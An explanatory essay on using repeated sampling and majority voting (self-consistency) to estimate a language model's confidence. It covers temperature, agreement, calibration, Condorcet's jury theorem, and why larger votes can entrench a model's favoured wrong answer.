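# Repeated sampling as a measure of a language model's belief, and when it reinforces systematic errors

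## From repeated answers to a degree of belief

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question because the software that runs it picks each piece of text partly at random. In repeated sampling, a researcher asks the question many times and treats each answer's share of the responses as a sign of how confident the model is in that answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the practice with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. If a model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer that it is around 95 percent confident in that answer. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer only about 40 percent confidence in Fincher.

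Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, point out that the makers of many commercial models withhold the internal probabilities and the training data, which rules out most older ways of measuring confidence. Anyone who can send a question and read the reply can still count answers. They can then use the counts to choose which answer to return, or which answers a person should check. But a model can also make the same mistake 95 times in a hundred, which gives the same count as the Fincher case.

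### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "Who directed Fight Club?", the first draw might give "David" and the second "Fincher". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "David" has probability 0.9 and "Fincher" has probability 0.98 after "David", the full name has a probability of about 0.88.

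The user can often adjust how random the sampling is, without changing what the model has learned, through a setting called temperature. The network first gives each token a raw score, and the software converts the scores x into probabilities with the formula pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are those the model learned. Any other temperature raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and the rescaled probabilities are about 0.69 and 0.31. At 0.4, the temperature Lyu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the more likely answer rises to 0.73. At 2 it falls to 0.55, and as the temperature approaches zero its probability approaches 1.

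The effect of temperature is harder to predict for longer answers, because temperature acts on every token in turn. Suppose a model starts its reasoning with method A 40 percent of the time and with method B 60 percent. Method A always leads to the answer 12. Method B leads to 12 in 40 percent of cases and to 15 in the rest. At temperature 1, the answer 12 has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. At temperature 0.5, this drops to 0.52 if each choice depends on a single token. Near zero, the model always starts with B and gives the answer 15, which has a probability of only 0.36 at temperature 1.

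Two other common settings exclude the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold p. With a very low p, repeated answers are almost always identical. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no cut-off as the least arbitrary choice, since it reproduces the probabilities that training produced. In practice, these settings may not be adjustable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that consumer chat interfaces do not expose the temperature and that its default value varies between providers. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 in its 2026 documentation as ignoring temperature, top-p and top-k. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without its sampling settings, and figures from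 different settings are not directly comparable.

### Counting the answers

Most samples contain much more than an answer. A reasoning model writes out long working before it replies, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats each complete run, with its own reasoning trace and final answer, as one sample. A further step must then extract the answer from the text. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, write this step as a function that maps "1 + 1 = 2. The answer is 2." to "2". For arithmetic, a simple text pattern is usually enough.

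Free text is harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, a model asked ten times where someone was born might answer "New York" four times, "New York City" three times, "Manhattan" twice and "Boston" once. Exact string matching puts the most common answer at 40 percent of the samples. Counting "New York" and "New York City" as the same answer raises that to 70 percent, and including "Manhattan" raises it to 90 percent. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) groups short answers using a separate entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. For long replies, it breaks the text into individual claims and checks each claim against the other samples. The confidence figure therefore depends partly on the grouping rule, and a second model's mistakes can raise or lower it.

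Once the answers are grouped, the largest group gives the plurality answer, which many papers call the majority answer even when fewer than half the samples give it. Agreement is the share of samples that give this answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses the equivalent quantity for free text, the probability mass on the largest group of answers with the same meaning, rather than entropy, which measures how spread out all the answers are. Agreement doesn't show how the remaining samples are distributed. A model that splits 100 samples 55 to 45 between two answers has the same agreement as one that gives its most frequent answer 55 times and spreads the other 45 samples evenly over nine alternatives. Lyu and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the two most frequent answers, which is 0.10 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

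### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known use of these counts. Researchers had recently found that models do better on many reasoning problems when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting). The usual procedure, greedy decoding, always took the most probable next token and so produced a single chain of reasoning. In the method they called self-consistency, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains for each question, ignored the reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer.

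The probability that a model ends on answer a is P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r, a | question), where r runs over every chain of reasoning that could lead to a. There are too many chains to list, but sampling draws each one with the probability the model gives it. The fraction of samples that end on a therefore estimates the whole sum, and the answer that wins the vote is the best guess at the model's most probable answer.

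Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning, however varied, agrees on its final answer more than incorrect reasoning does, because there are many ways to make a mistake and they lead to different answers. In one of the paper's examples, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he travelled between the stops. Under greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop came at mile 45 and subtracted 20 from that.

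This claim is about errors as much as right answers, and it should fail on some questions. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong chains give the same answer. Wrong chains can also agree when a problem's wording invites one particular misreading. Henry's 40 is a natural mistake, and a model that made it in most of its chains would return 40 by vote.

Voting over 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The other three models in the study gained from about 3 points, for the weakest, to nearly 18. These scores are now dated, but a side result is still relevant. Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model gave to the chain's text, and got 74.1 percent, practically the same as the plain vote. The models assigned about the same probability to good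 and bad chains, so the useful signal was whether separate chains reached the same answer.

Wang and colleagues found that GSM8K questions with higher agreement had higher accuracy. In a few lines of the paper, they proposed that low agreement could serve as a warning, giving the model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". Treating high agreement as a reason for trust goes further than this and is riskier, because *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) later found that the correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in every test but never above 0.6.

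### What the shares might estimate

Suppose the plurality answer has a share of 0.7. That number could be part of an estimate of the model's answer distribution, which is the probability of each possible final answer given this question and these sampling settings. It could also estimate the chance that the plurality answer is right, which is what a user normally wants to know. Or it could be part of an estimate of the true answer distribution, in which a perfect respondent should put all the weight on one answer if only one is right, and otherwise match the real frequencies. Sampling guarantees only the first reading, and the other two need further justification.

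A model asked for the capital of Australia might give Sydney as its final answer in 70 of 100 samples and Canberra in 30. Its answer distribution is then roughly 0.7 and 0.3, while the true answer distribution puts everything on Canberra. The plurality answer is wrong, so anyone who knows the capital would put its chance of being right far below 0.7. Someone who doesn't know could still use 0.7 as a forecast, but could test it only by collecting many questions with similar agreement and checking how often the plurality answer was correct.

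Suppose we now ask the model to simulate one draw from a bag of six red balls and four blue ones and name the color. Either color is acceptable, and a perfect respondent would answer red 60 percent of the time. A model that answers red in 99 of 100 samples favors the more likely color but gets the distribution badly wrong. However often its samples agree, "red" has a 0.6 probability of matching a real draw. A model with exactly the right distribution would show agreement of only 0.6, so a rule that equates low agreement with ignorance would flag it even though it did the task perfectly.

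Degree of belief is also distinct from agreement between repeated answers. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70 percent is stating a posterior belief, the probability a rational agent assigns after taking the evidence into account. If she is sensible and is asked a hundred times for a yes or no on whether it will rain, she will say yes every time, so her agreement is 1 even though her belief is 0.7. Keeling and Street raise a more general doubt. They think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive, and they accept that a suitable temperature removes one distortion. But they find no account of the mechanism by which a belief of 0.7 would show up as 70 answers in a hundred.

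*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) avoids the assumption by treating belief as a hidden number and inferring it from many kinds of output. At temperature 1, Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, one hidden number per case predicted the held-out responses well, ranking them correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Stated probabilities tracked that number fairly closely. The stronger models' decisions came close to following a threshold rule, in which the model makes one choice when its belief is above a certain level and the opposite choice when it is below. Under such a rule, beliefs of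 0.7 and 0.95 can both produce almost unanimous decisions. If the same holds for ordinary questions, answer shares may be a worse guide to degree of belief for stronger models than for weaker ones.

### Sampling error, systematic error and calibration

Two different things can put a sampled share far from the truth. Sampling error is the luck of the draw. Systematic error is an error the model tends to repeat on a question, and more draws only reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues separate the luck of the draw from everything else with a short formula. Let p be the model's true probability of giving some answer, n the number of samples, and c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared gap between the sampled share and c is

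p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

In the Sydney example, p is 0.7 and c is 0. The first term is 0.021 with 10 samples, about 0.005 with 40, and nearly zero with 4,000. The second term is 0.49 regardless of the number of samples. Forty samples will usually put Sydney's share somewhere between 0.55 and 0.85. With thousands, the share will be very close to 0.70, and the vote will be even more likely to pick the wrong city. Zhou and colleagues call the second term model error. It is broader than systematic error, because it is also above zero when the answer is right but its probability is below 1.

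Lyu and colleagues saw the first term become negligible in practice. With GPT-3.5-turbo, their confidence scores improved sharply over the first few samples and usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. How much error then remains depends on the model and the questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The model was right all ten times on 48.2 percent of the questions, wrong all ten times on 36.5 percent, and sometimes right on the remaining 15.4 percent. These counts don't show whether ten wrong answers were one mistake repeated or ten different ones. Ten different mistakes give an agreement of 0.1, which is a clear warning, while one mistake repeated ten times gives an agreement of 1.

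Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over a set of questions. If agreement is 0.8 on each of 100 questions and the plurality answer is right on 80 of them, agreement is calibrated for that group. To score a mixed set, researchers group the questions by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If 100 questions have agreement of 0.9 and 75 correct answers, and another 100 have agreement of 0.6 and 60 correct answers, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.075.

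A low ECE does not mean that a confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones. In a perfectly calibrated group at 0.9, one answer in ten is wrong but has the same score as the rest. A method that assigned 0.7 to every question would have an ECE of zero on any set where 70 percent of the answers were right, yet it would be useless for finding the wrong ones. Researchers measure how well a score separates the two with AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

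Calibration also depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers on each of 100 questions, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, and the more likely answer is right on 60 of them. With enough samples at temperature 1, agreement is 0.6, which matches the accuracy. At temperature 0.5, agreement rises to 0.69, but the more likely answers are the same and accuracy is still 0.6. Calibration on one set of questions also doesn't guarantee calibration on out-of-distribution questions, which are unlike those in the model's training data or in the set that researchers used to fit the confidence measure.

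## What majority voting converges to

The square root of the sampling-error term, p(1 − p)/n, is the standard error, the typical distance between a sampled share and the model's true probability p. Since p is unknown, the sampled share replaces it in the formula. For an answer that appears in 40 of 50 samples, the share is 0.8 and the standard error is about 0.06, so the model's probability is probably between 0.69 and 0.91. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, or 200, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600.

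The formula applies to an answer chosen before the votes are counted. The plurality answer is chosen because it got the most votes, so in a small batch its share tends to be higher than its probability. If a model spreads its answers evenly over ten options, some option will nearly always get at least two votes in a batch of ten, a share of 0.2 or more, although each option has a probability of 0.1. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, avoid this bias by using one batch of samples to pick the leading answer and a separate batch to measure its share.

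Additional samples give more precise information only about the model. The fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia influenced the model's training text, which shaped its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings then fix the answer distribution, and every sample is a draw from it. If that distribution gives Sydney a probability of 0.7, the next sample has a 0.7 chance of being Sydney, whatever the capital is.

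The first few samples can still help someone who doesn't know the capital, because they show which answer the model favors, and a model's favored answers are often right. Once the user knows the answer distribution, more samples add no evidence about the capital. Going from 50 samples to 5,000 cuts the standard error of the answer's share from 0.06 to below 0.006, but a user who would have trusted the answer at a share of 0.80 has no reason to trust it more or less at 0.803.

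### The most probable answer wins

With enough samples, the vote returns the answer that the model is most likely to give. If each sample scores +1 for that answer, −1 for one particular rival and 0 for anything else, the average score tends to the gap between the two answers' probabilities. This gap is positive, so the lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples and the chance that the rival is ahead falls to zero. If the number of rivals is finite, the chance that any of them is ahead also falls to zero. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) applies this argument to answer probabilities summed over every reasoning path, which self-consistency estimates.

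*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that as the number of samples grows, the right answer's chance of outvoting a particular wrong answer tends to 1 if the model gives the right answer more often, to 0 if less often, and to one half if the two are equally probable. Over a benchmark, the vote's accuracy therefore tends to the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most probable one.

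Suppose each sample has a 45 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 55 percent chance of giving the same wrong answer. A majority vote over three samples is right 43 percent of the time, a vote over 65 about 21 percent, and a vote over 201 about 8 percent.

Now suppose the right answer has a probability of only 0.30, and seven wrong answers have a probability of 0.10 each. A single sample is right less often than before. In 65 samples, however, the right answer gets an average of 19.5 votes and each wrong answer gets 6.5, so the vote is right about 97 percent of the time.

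Agreement does not reliably show whether the vote is right. It tends to 0.55 in the first case, where the vote is wrong, and to 0.30 in the second, where the vote is right. A rule that accepted only answers with more than half the votes would accept the wrong answer in the first case and reject the correct answer in the second.

When a model favors one wrong answer to a question, every extra pair of votes makes the majority answer less likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore wrong to list, as a key property of self-consistency, that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples. Its explanation assumes either that the right answer has a probability above one half or that the wrong answers are scattered, and voting does help under those assumptions.

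### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two alternatives by majority vote, as a jury chooses between guilty and innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls it the first and simplest result of its kind. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half (competence), and that the votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and tends to 1. If 65 jurors are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 79 percent of the time. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 21 percent of the time, as in the first case above.

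Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes such results as the technical core of arguments for the "wisdom of crowds". Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's *Certified Self-Consistency* (2025) treats the convergence of self-consistency as a direct extension of Condorcet's theorem to more than two answers. The extension relaxes the competence assumption by requiring only that the right answer be more probable than each other answer, not that its probability be above one half. This is why 0.30 was enough in the second case.

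### Independent votes, shared preferences

The theorem's competence assumption fails when a language model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. A common account instead blames a lack of independence, because all the samples come from one model and share its biases. But the samples are independent given the question. When a researcher sends the same prompt 65 times with fixed settings, each run starts from the same text, uses fresh random draws and receives nothing from the other runs. The calculation in which accuracy fell from 45 percent to 21 assumed complete independence, so the drop came from the model's tendency to give the wrong answer.

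Errors in repeated samples appear correlated when we pool questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions in a test and a 0.3 chance on the other half, so its overall error rate is 40 percent. If we pick a question at random and the first sample is wrong, the question is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance that a second sample is also wrong rises to 62.5 percent. But if we already know a question's error rate, the first sample doesn't help us predict the second.

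Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured this pooled correlation with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, at temperature 1. They scored each sample by whether it matched the leading answer, not by whether it was correct. The correlation between two samples from the same question was 0.44 on GSM8K and 0.48 on AIME, a harder set from an American high-school mathematics competition. At 0.48, even an unlimited number of samples from one AIME problem is worth only about two independent observations for estimating the average over all such problems. A researcher who wants that average and pays only per sample should take one sample from each of as many problems as possible. Estimating the model's answer distribution on one problem instead requires many samples from that problem.

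Samples can also be correlated within a single question if they share some of their randomness. Some search methods sample the opening of a solution once and then generate many continuations from it. The continuations are independent given that opening, but if it contains a mistake, they all start from that mistake. Counting their answers estimates the model's answer distribution given that opening, which may differ from its overall distribution.

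Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the true state of the world to be the latest common cause of the jurors' votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that every juror has seen. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict, even if its members think independently. The prompt and the trained weights play the same role for repeated samples.

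Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers independent draws can explain. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from some batches of samples, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a held-out batch. They used five Qwen and Gemma models, with four batches of 32 votes per question at temperature 0.7. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on wrong answers on AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

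For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of this agreement on GPQA-Diamond and only 59 to 78 percent on AIME. These figures come from public data that doesn't record the sampling settings, so the comparison between model families is weak. When the preferences could vary from batch to batch, the simulation produced more agreement than was observed. The agreement it had failed to reproduce may therefore come from differences between batches, and is not good evidence that samples from the same prompt influence one another.

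The remedy depends on which assumption fails. When the model prefers a wrong answer, drawing more independent samples only makes that answer more certain to win the vote. Those samples would fix the problem if correlation were the cause. Varying the prompt or the temperature can help, but only by changing which answer is most probable.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Most tests mix questions where voting helps with questions where it hurts. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) showed that accuracy on such a mixture can rise over the first few votes and then fall. The analysis uses questions with two possible answers and an odd number of votes, K.

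Let p be the probability that one sample is right, and consider adding two votes. They can change the verdict only if one side was ahead by a single vote and both new votes go to the other side. Write M for (K + 1)/2, the smallest number of votes that wins. The probability of turning a right verdict into a wrong one is C(K, M) pᴹ(1 − p)ᴹ⁺¹, where C(K, M) is the number of ways to choose M votes out of K. The probability of turning a wrong verdict into a right one is C(K, M) pᴹ⁺¹(1 − p)ᴹ. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in accuracy:

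C(K, M) × [p(1 − p)]ᴹ × (2p − 1)

The last factor makes the change positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor makes the changes shrink slowly when p is close to one half, where p(1 − p) is near its maximum of one quarter, and quickly when p is close to 0 or 1.

Take a test in which 60 percent of the questions are easy, with p = 0.85, and 40 percent are hard, with p = 0.40. The expected accuracy, in percent, is:

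| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 40.0 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 35.2 | 70.4 |
| 5 | 97.3 | 31.7 | 71.1 |
| 9 | 99.4 | 26.7 | 70.3 |
| 65 | over 99.9 | about 5 | about 62 |
| no limit | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The first few votes produce almost all of the possible accuracy gain on the easy questions, but accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling slowly as the number of votes grows. Overall accuracy is therefore highest here with five votes, and a very large number of votes gives lower accuracy than a single sample.

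In general, accuracy rises and then falls with more votes when two conditions hold. The probability of a correct answer must be further from one half on the easy questions than on the hard ones, so that the gains on the easy questions run out first. There must also be enough easy questions for the first extra votes to raise overall accuracy, which means more than about 35 percent of the test when the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.40. Chen and colleagues print this second condition with the inequality reversed in their theorem, but the formula for adding two votes and their own results for these probabilities support the version given here. If the hard questions are further from one half, accuracy can instead fall first and recover later.

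Chen and colleagues also found the rise and fall in real data. They collected 400 answers per question from GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 0.1 and simulated votes of different sizes by redrawing from those answers. In one test, on the 500 claims to check in AVeriTeC, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000. The model gave the right answer to one claim 67 percent of the time, so voting made it reliable on that claim. On another, it gave the right answer 34 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 56 percent of the time, so large votes reliably chose the wrong answer. Because this is an old model at an unusually low temperature, benchmark audits are better evidence of how often voting does harm.

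### What a guarantee for voting certifies

Several researchers have given statistical guarantees for the vote. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that if there are k possible answers and the probabilities of the top two differ by δ, the vote over n samples misses the most probable answer with probability at most (k − 1)e^(−nδ²/2). In the case with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, δ is 0.10, and about 600 samples push this bound below 5 percent. The bound is conservative, and a direct calculation shows that about 270 samples are enough. With that many samples, the vote returns the model's most probable answer with 95 percent confidence, but in this case that answer is wrong. When Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write here that the vote "is correct", they mean that it matches the most probable answer.

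Nobody knows δ in advance, so the paper also proposes a rule for deciding when to stop sampling. After each sample, the rule updates two scores. One measures the evidence that the leading answer is more probable than the runner-up, and the other measures the evidence that it is more probable than all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both scores pass 1/ε, where ε is the error rate the user will accept. Checking the count repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks convincing would normally produce too many false alarms, but the way the scores are built prevents this.

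Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the rule on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. With ε at 0.1 and a limit of 100 samples per problem, the rule used about 75 samples on average and scored 62.2 percent, the same as using all 100. Most of the gain came from the first ten samples, which raised accuracy from 47.1 percent for a single answer to 61.6 percent. The next 90 samples made it more certain which answers the model favored, but nearly 38 percent of the final answers were still wrong.

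*CITE* (2026) tests a similar procedure and checks for false alarms by counting how often it certifies the model's second most frequent answer as the most probable one. A certificate also covers only its own question, not the model's behavior on a benchmark in general. In the AIME test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's rule gave strong evidence on 24 percent of the problems that the leading answer had more than half the probability, but the leading answer's average probability across all the problems was less than half.

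### The missing uncertainty about the model

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan say the answer distribution captures the model's "epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. If it does, returning the most probable answer is the best policy, because it minimizes the expected number of errors under the model's own beliefs. Bayesian statistics gives a reason to doubt that the answer distribution captures this uncertainty.

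A Bayesian starts with a range of hypotheses, gives each a probability based on the data, and averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads twice in two tosses. The best-fitting hypothesis is that the coin always lands heads. Someone who adopts that hypothesis and simulates a thousand further tosses gets a thousand heads. A Bayesian who at first considered every bias equally likely still gives some probability to less extreme biases, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.75. Simulating more tosses from the best-fitting coin can never recover that 0.75, because the simulation leaves out the uncertainty about the coin's bias.

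A trained language model is similarly one setting of the weights out of many that might have fitted the training data about as well. The Bayesian prediction for answer a is

P(a | question, data) = ∫ P(a | question, w) P(w | data) dw

where the integral runs over possible settings w. Repeated sampling keeps w fixed and sums only over the reasoning paths that this one model can take. Wang and colleagues acknowledged part of the difference when they introduced self-consistency. They contrasted it with ordinary ensembles, which combine several separately trained models, and called it a "self-ensemble" on top of a single one. Imagine ten models trained on the same data from different random starting points. If six always answer A to some question and four always answer B, the group suggests a belief of about 0.6 in A. Whichever model a user happens to have will show an agreement of 1.

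The best reply is that the averaging may already have happened during training. For example, a network could be trained on millions of short sequences of coin tosses, each from a different coin, with every bias equally common. Among the sequences that open with two heads, the third toss is heads three times in four. Training rewards the network for predicting the next item with the right probability, so a network that learns the task well will assign 0.75 to heads after two heads. Sampling from it gives the Bayesian answer even though its weights are fixed, because the function they compute already accounts for the uncertainty about the coin.

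Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues developed this idea for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They considered documents that each have a hidden "concept", which a model must infer from the earlier text to predict the later text. For an idealized class of such documents, they proved that a model that has learned the training distribution can infer the concept shared by a prompt's examples, and that its prediction implicitly averages over the concepts that remain possible.

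Answer shares can measure belief in this way only if the question resembles the training data closely enough. A network trained on coins of every bias will still predict heads with probability 0.75 after two heads, even if the coin comes from a collection that is nearly all fair, where the right figure is close to 0.5. Training must also have brought the model close to the best possible predictions for that kind of question, which is more plausible for patterns that appear millions of times than for a fact that appears once. Where the data don't determine the function, separately trained models will still disagree, and averaging over hidden concepts within one model doesn't measure that disagreement. Experiments with known answer distributions can test how close real models come to the best possible predictions.

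Later training and sampling must also preserve the probabilities learned in this first stage of training. Further training that rewards only the right final answer can push a model toward giving its best guess every time, and sampling at a low temperature does the same. The effect of reasoning before answering depends on how each chain of reasoning treats the hypotheses. If each chain adopts one hypothesis, in proportion to its posterior probability, and answers accordingly, then counting answers averages over the hypotheses. If each chain instead weighs all the hypotheses and reports the most likely answer, the samples will be unanimous even when the evidence favors that answer by only 70 to 30.

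Even if all of this holds, the result is a posterior prediction of text. It matches the probability that an answer is true only where the share of training text giving that answer equals that probability. If seven in ten of the relevant documents wrongly named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a perfect Bayesian predictor of those documents would answer Sydney 70 percent of the time.

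## Why sampled frequencies sometimes match accuracy

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this training can calibrate the model's answer shares without anyone intending it. If a model's agreement is consistently higher than its accuracy, a simple adjustment would make it better at predicting text, and training should already have made that adjustment. Unlike the Bayesian argument, this one doesn't assume that the model is close to the best possible predictor. It can also be used to predict where calibration should fail.

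### Semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues group replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fall into one class. They call the probability of the largest class the semantic confidence, which can be estimated from the agreement among sampled replies. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, at every level of semantic confidence, the accuracy of the plurality answer matches that level.

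Under this definition, a model can be calibrated while getting most questions wrong. For example, a model is perfectly calibrated if it spreads its samples evenly over ten answers and its plurality answer is right one time in ten.

### Miscalibration as a missed saving

Training on text minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

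Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent. To correct this, we could multiply the probability of every reply in the largest class by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the largest class from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises the rest from 0.3 to 0.4. On the 60 percent of questions where the largest class is right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. On the other 40 percent, it falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, so the average loss falls by about 0.023 per question. The adjustment is the same for every question in the group, so it doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong.

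Adjustments of this kind raise or lower the probability of the largest class by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment would reduce its average loss on that set.

The core of the proof is short. Take the questions where the model has confidence c and accuracy a, and multiply the probability of the largest class by eᵗ before rescaling. The average loss changes by

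ln(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in t in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upward everywhere, no value of t lowers the loss.

The possible reduction in loss shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Correcting a confidence of 0.61 to 0.60 reduces the loss by only about 0.0002 per question, a hundredth of the reduction in the first example, so training corrects small errors only weakly. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect approximate rather than perfect calibration in practice.

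### From the theorem to real models

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that real models have already achieved these reductions in loss when the adjustment is easy for the model to learn, but the theorem doesn't prove this. They cite partial support from Błasiok and colleagues, who proved that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the slightly larger network with the lowest loss can't reduce its loss further by using them. Real training isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss, so this result doesn't prove the assumption either.

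The assumption is plausible partly because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving, and Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is why some classifiers are severely overconfident.

Which adjustments are easy to learn depends on how they change the probabilities of individual tokens, because a model writes one token at a time and can't change the probability of a whole reply directly. Suppose it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia with probability 0.7, and the adjustment should multiply the probability of every Sydney reply by 0.643. A reply that opens with "Sydney" will almost certainly give Sydney as the answer, so the multiplier for that opening is about 0.643. The multiplier for "Canberra" is about 1, because replies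 that open with it rarely give Sydney. "The" could lead to either city, and if 70 percent of the replies that start with it give Sydney, its multiplier is 0.75. In general, the multiplier for each possible next token is 1 + (eᵗ − 1)g, where eᵗ is the multiplier for whole replies in the largest class (here, Sydney) and g is the probability that a reply continuing with that token will end in that class.

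To make the adjustment, then, a model must be able to estimate which answer its reply will reach, but it doesn't need to know the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these estimates are available at every point in the reply, a small circuit added to the model could compute the adjusted probabilities. But training might not find this circuit, so it is still a conjecture that a model that can predict its own answers will learn the adjustment.

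For their experiments, they simplify the condition to whether the model can predict its answer distribution from the question alone, before it writes the first token, which they reason is probably the hardest point at which to predict it. Their full conjecture is that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can easily learn to make this prediction.

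The conjecture covers only the largest share. Calibrating all the shares at once would require far more adjustments than a model could plausibly learn, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect it to happen. If a model splits its answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the theory gives some reason to trust the 0.6 but not the 0.3 or the 0.1.

### Three predictions

Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Given a trivia question, a model can often predict which answers it might give and roughly how often. Wording shouldn't affect calibration, so one-word answers and full sentences should be about equally well calibrated.

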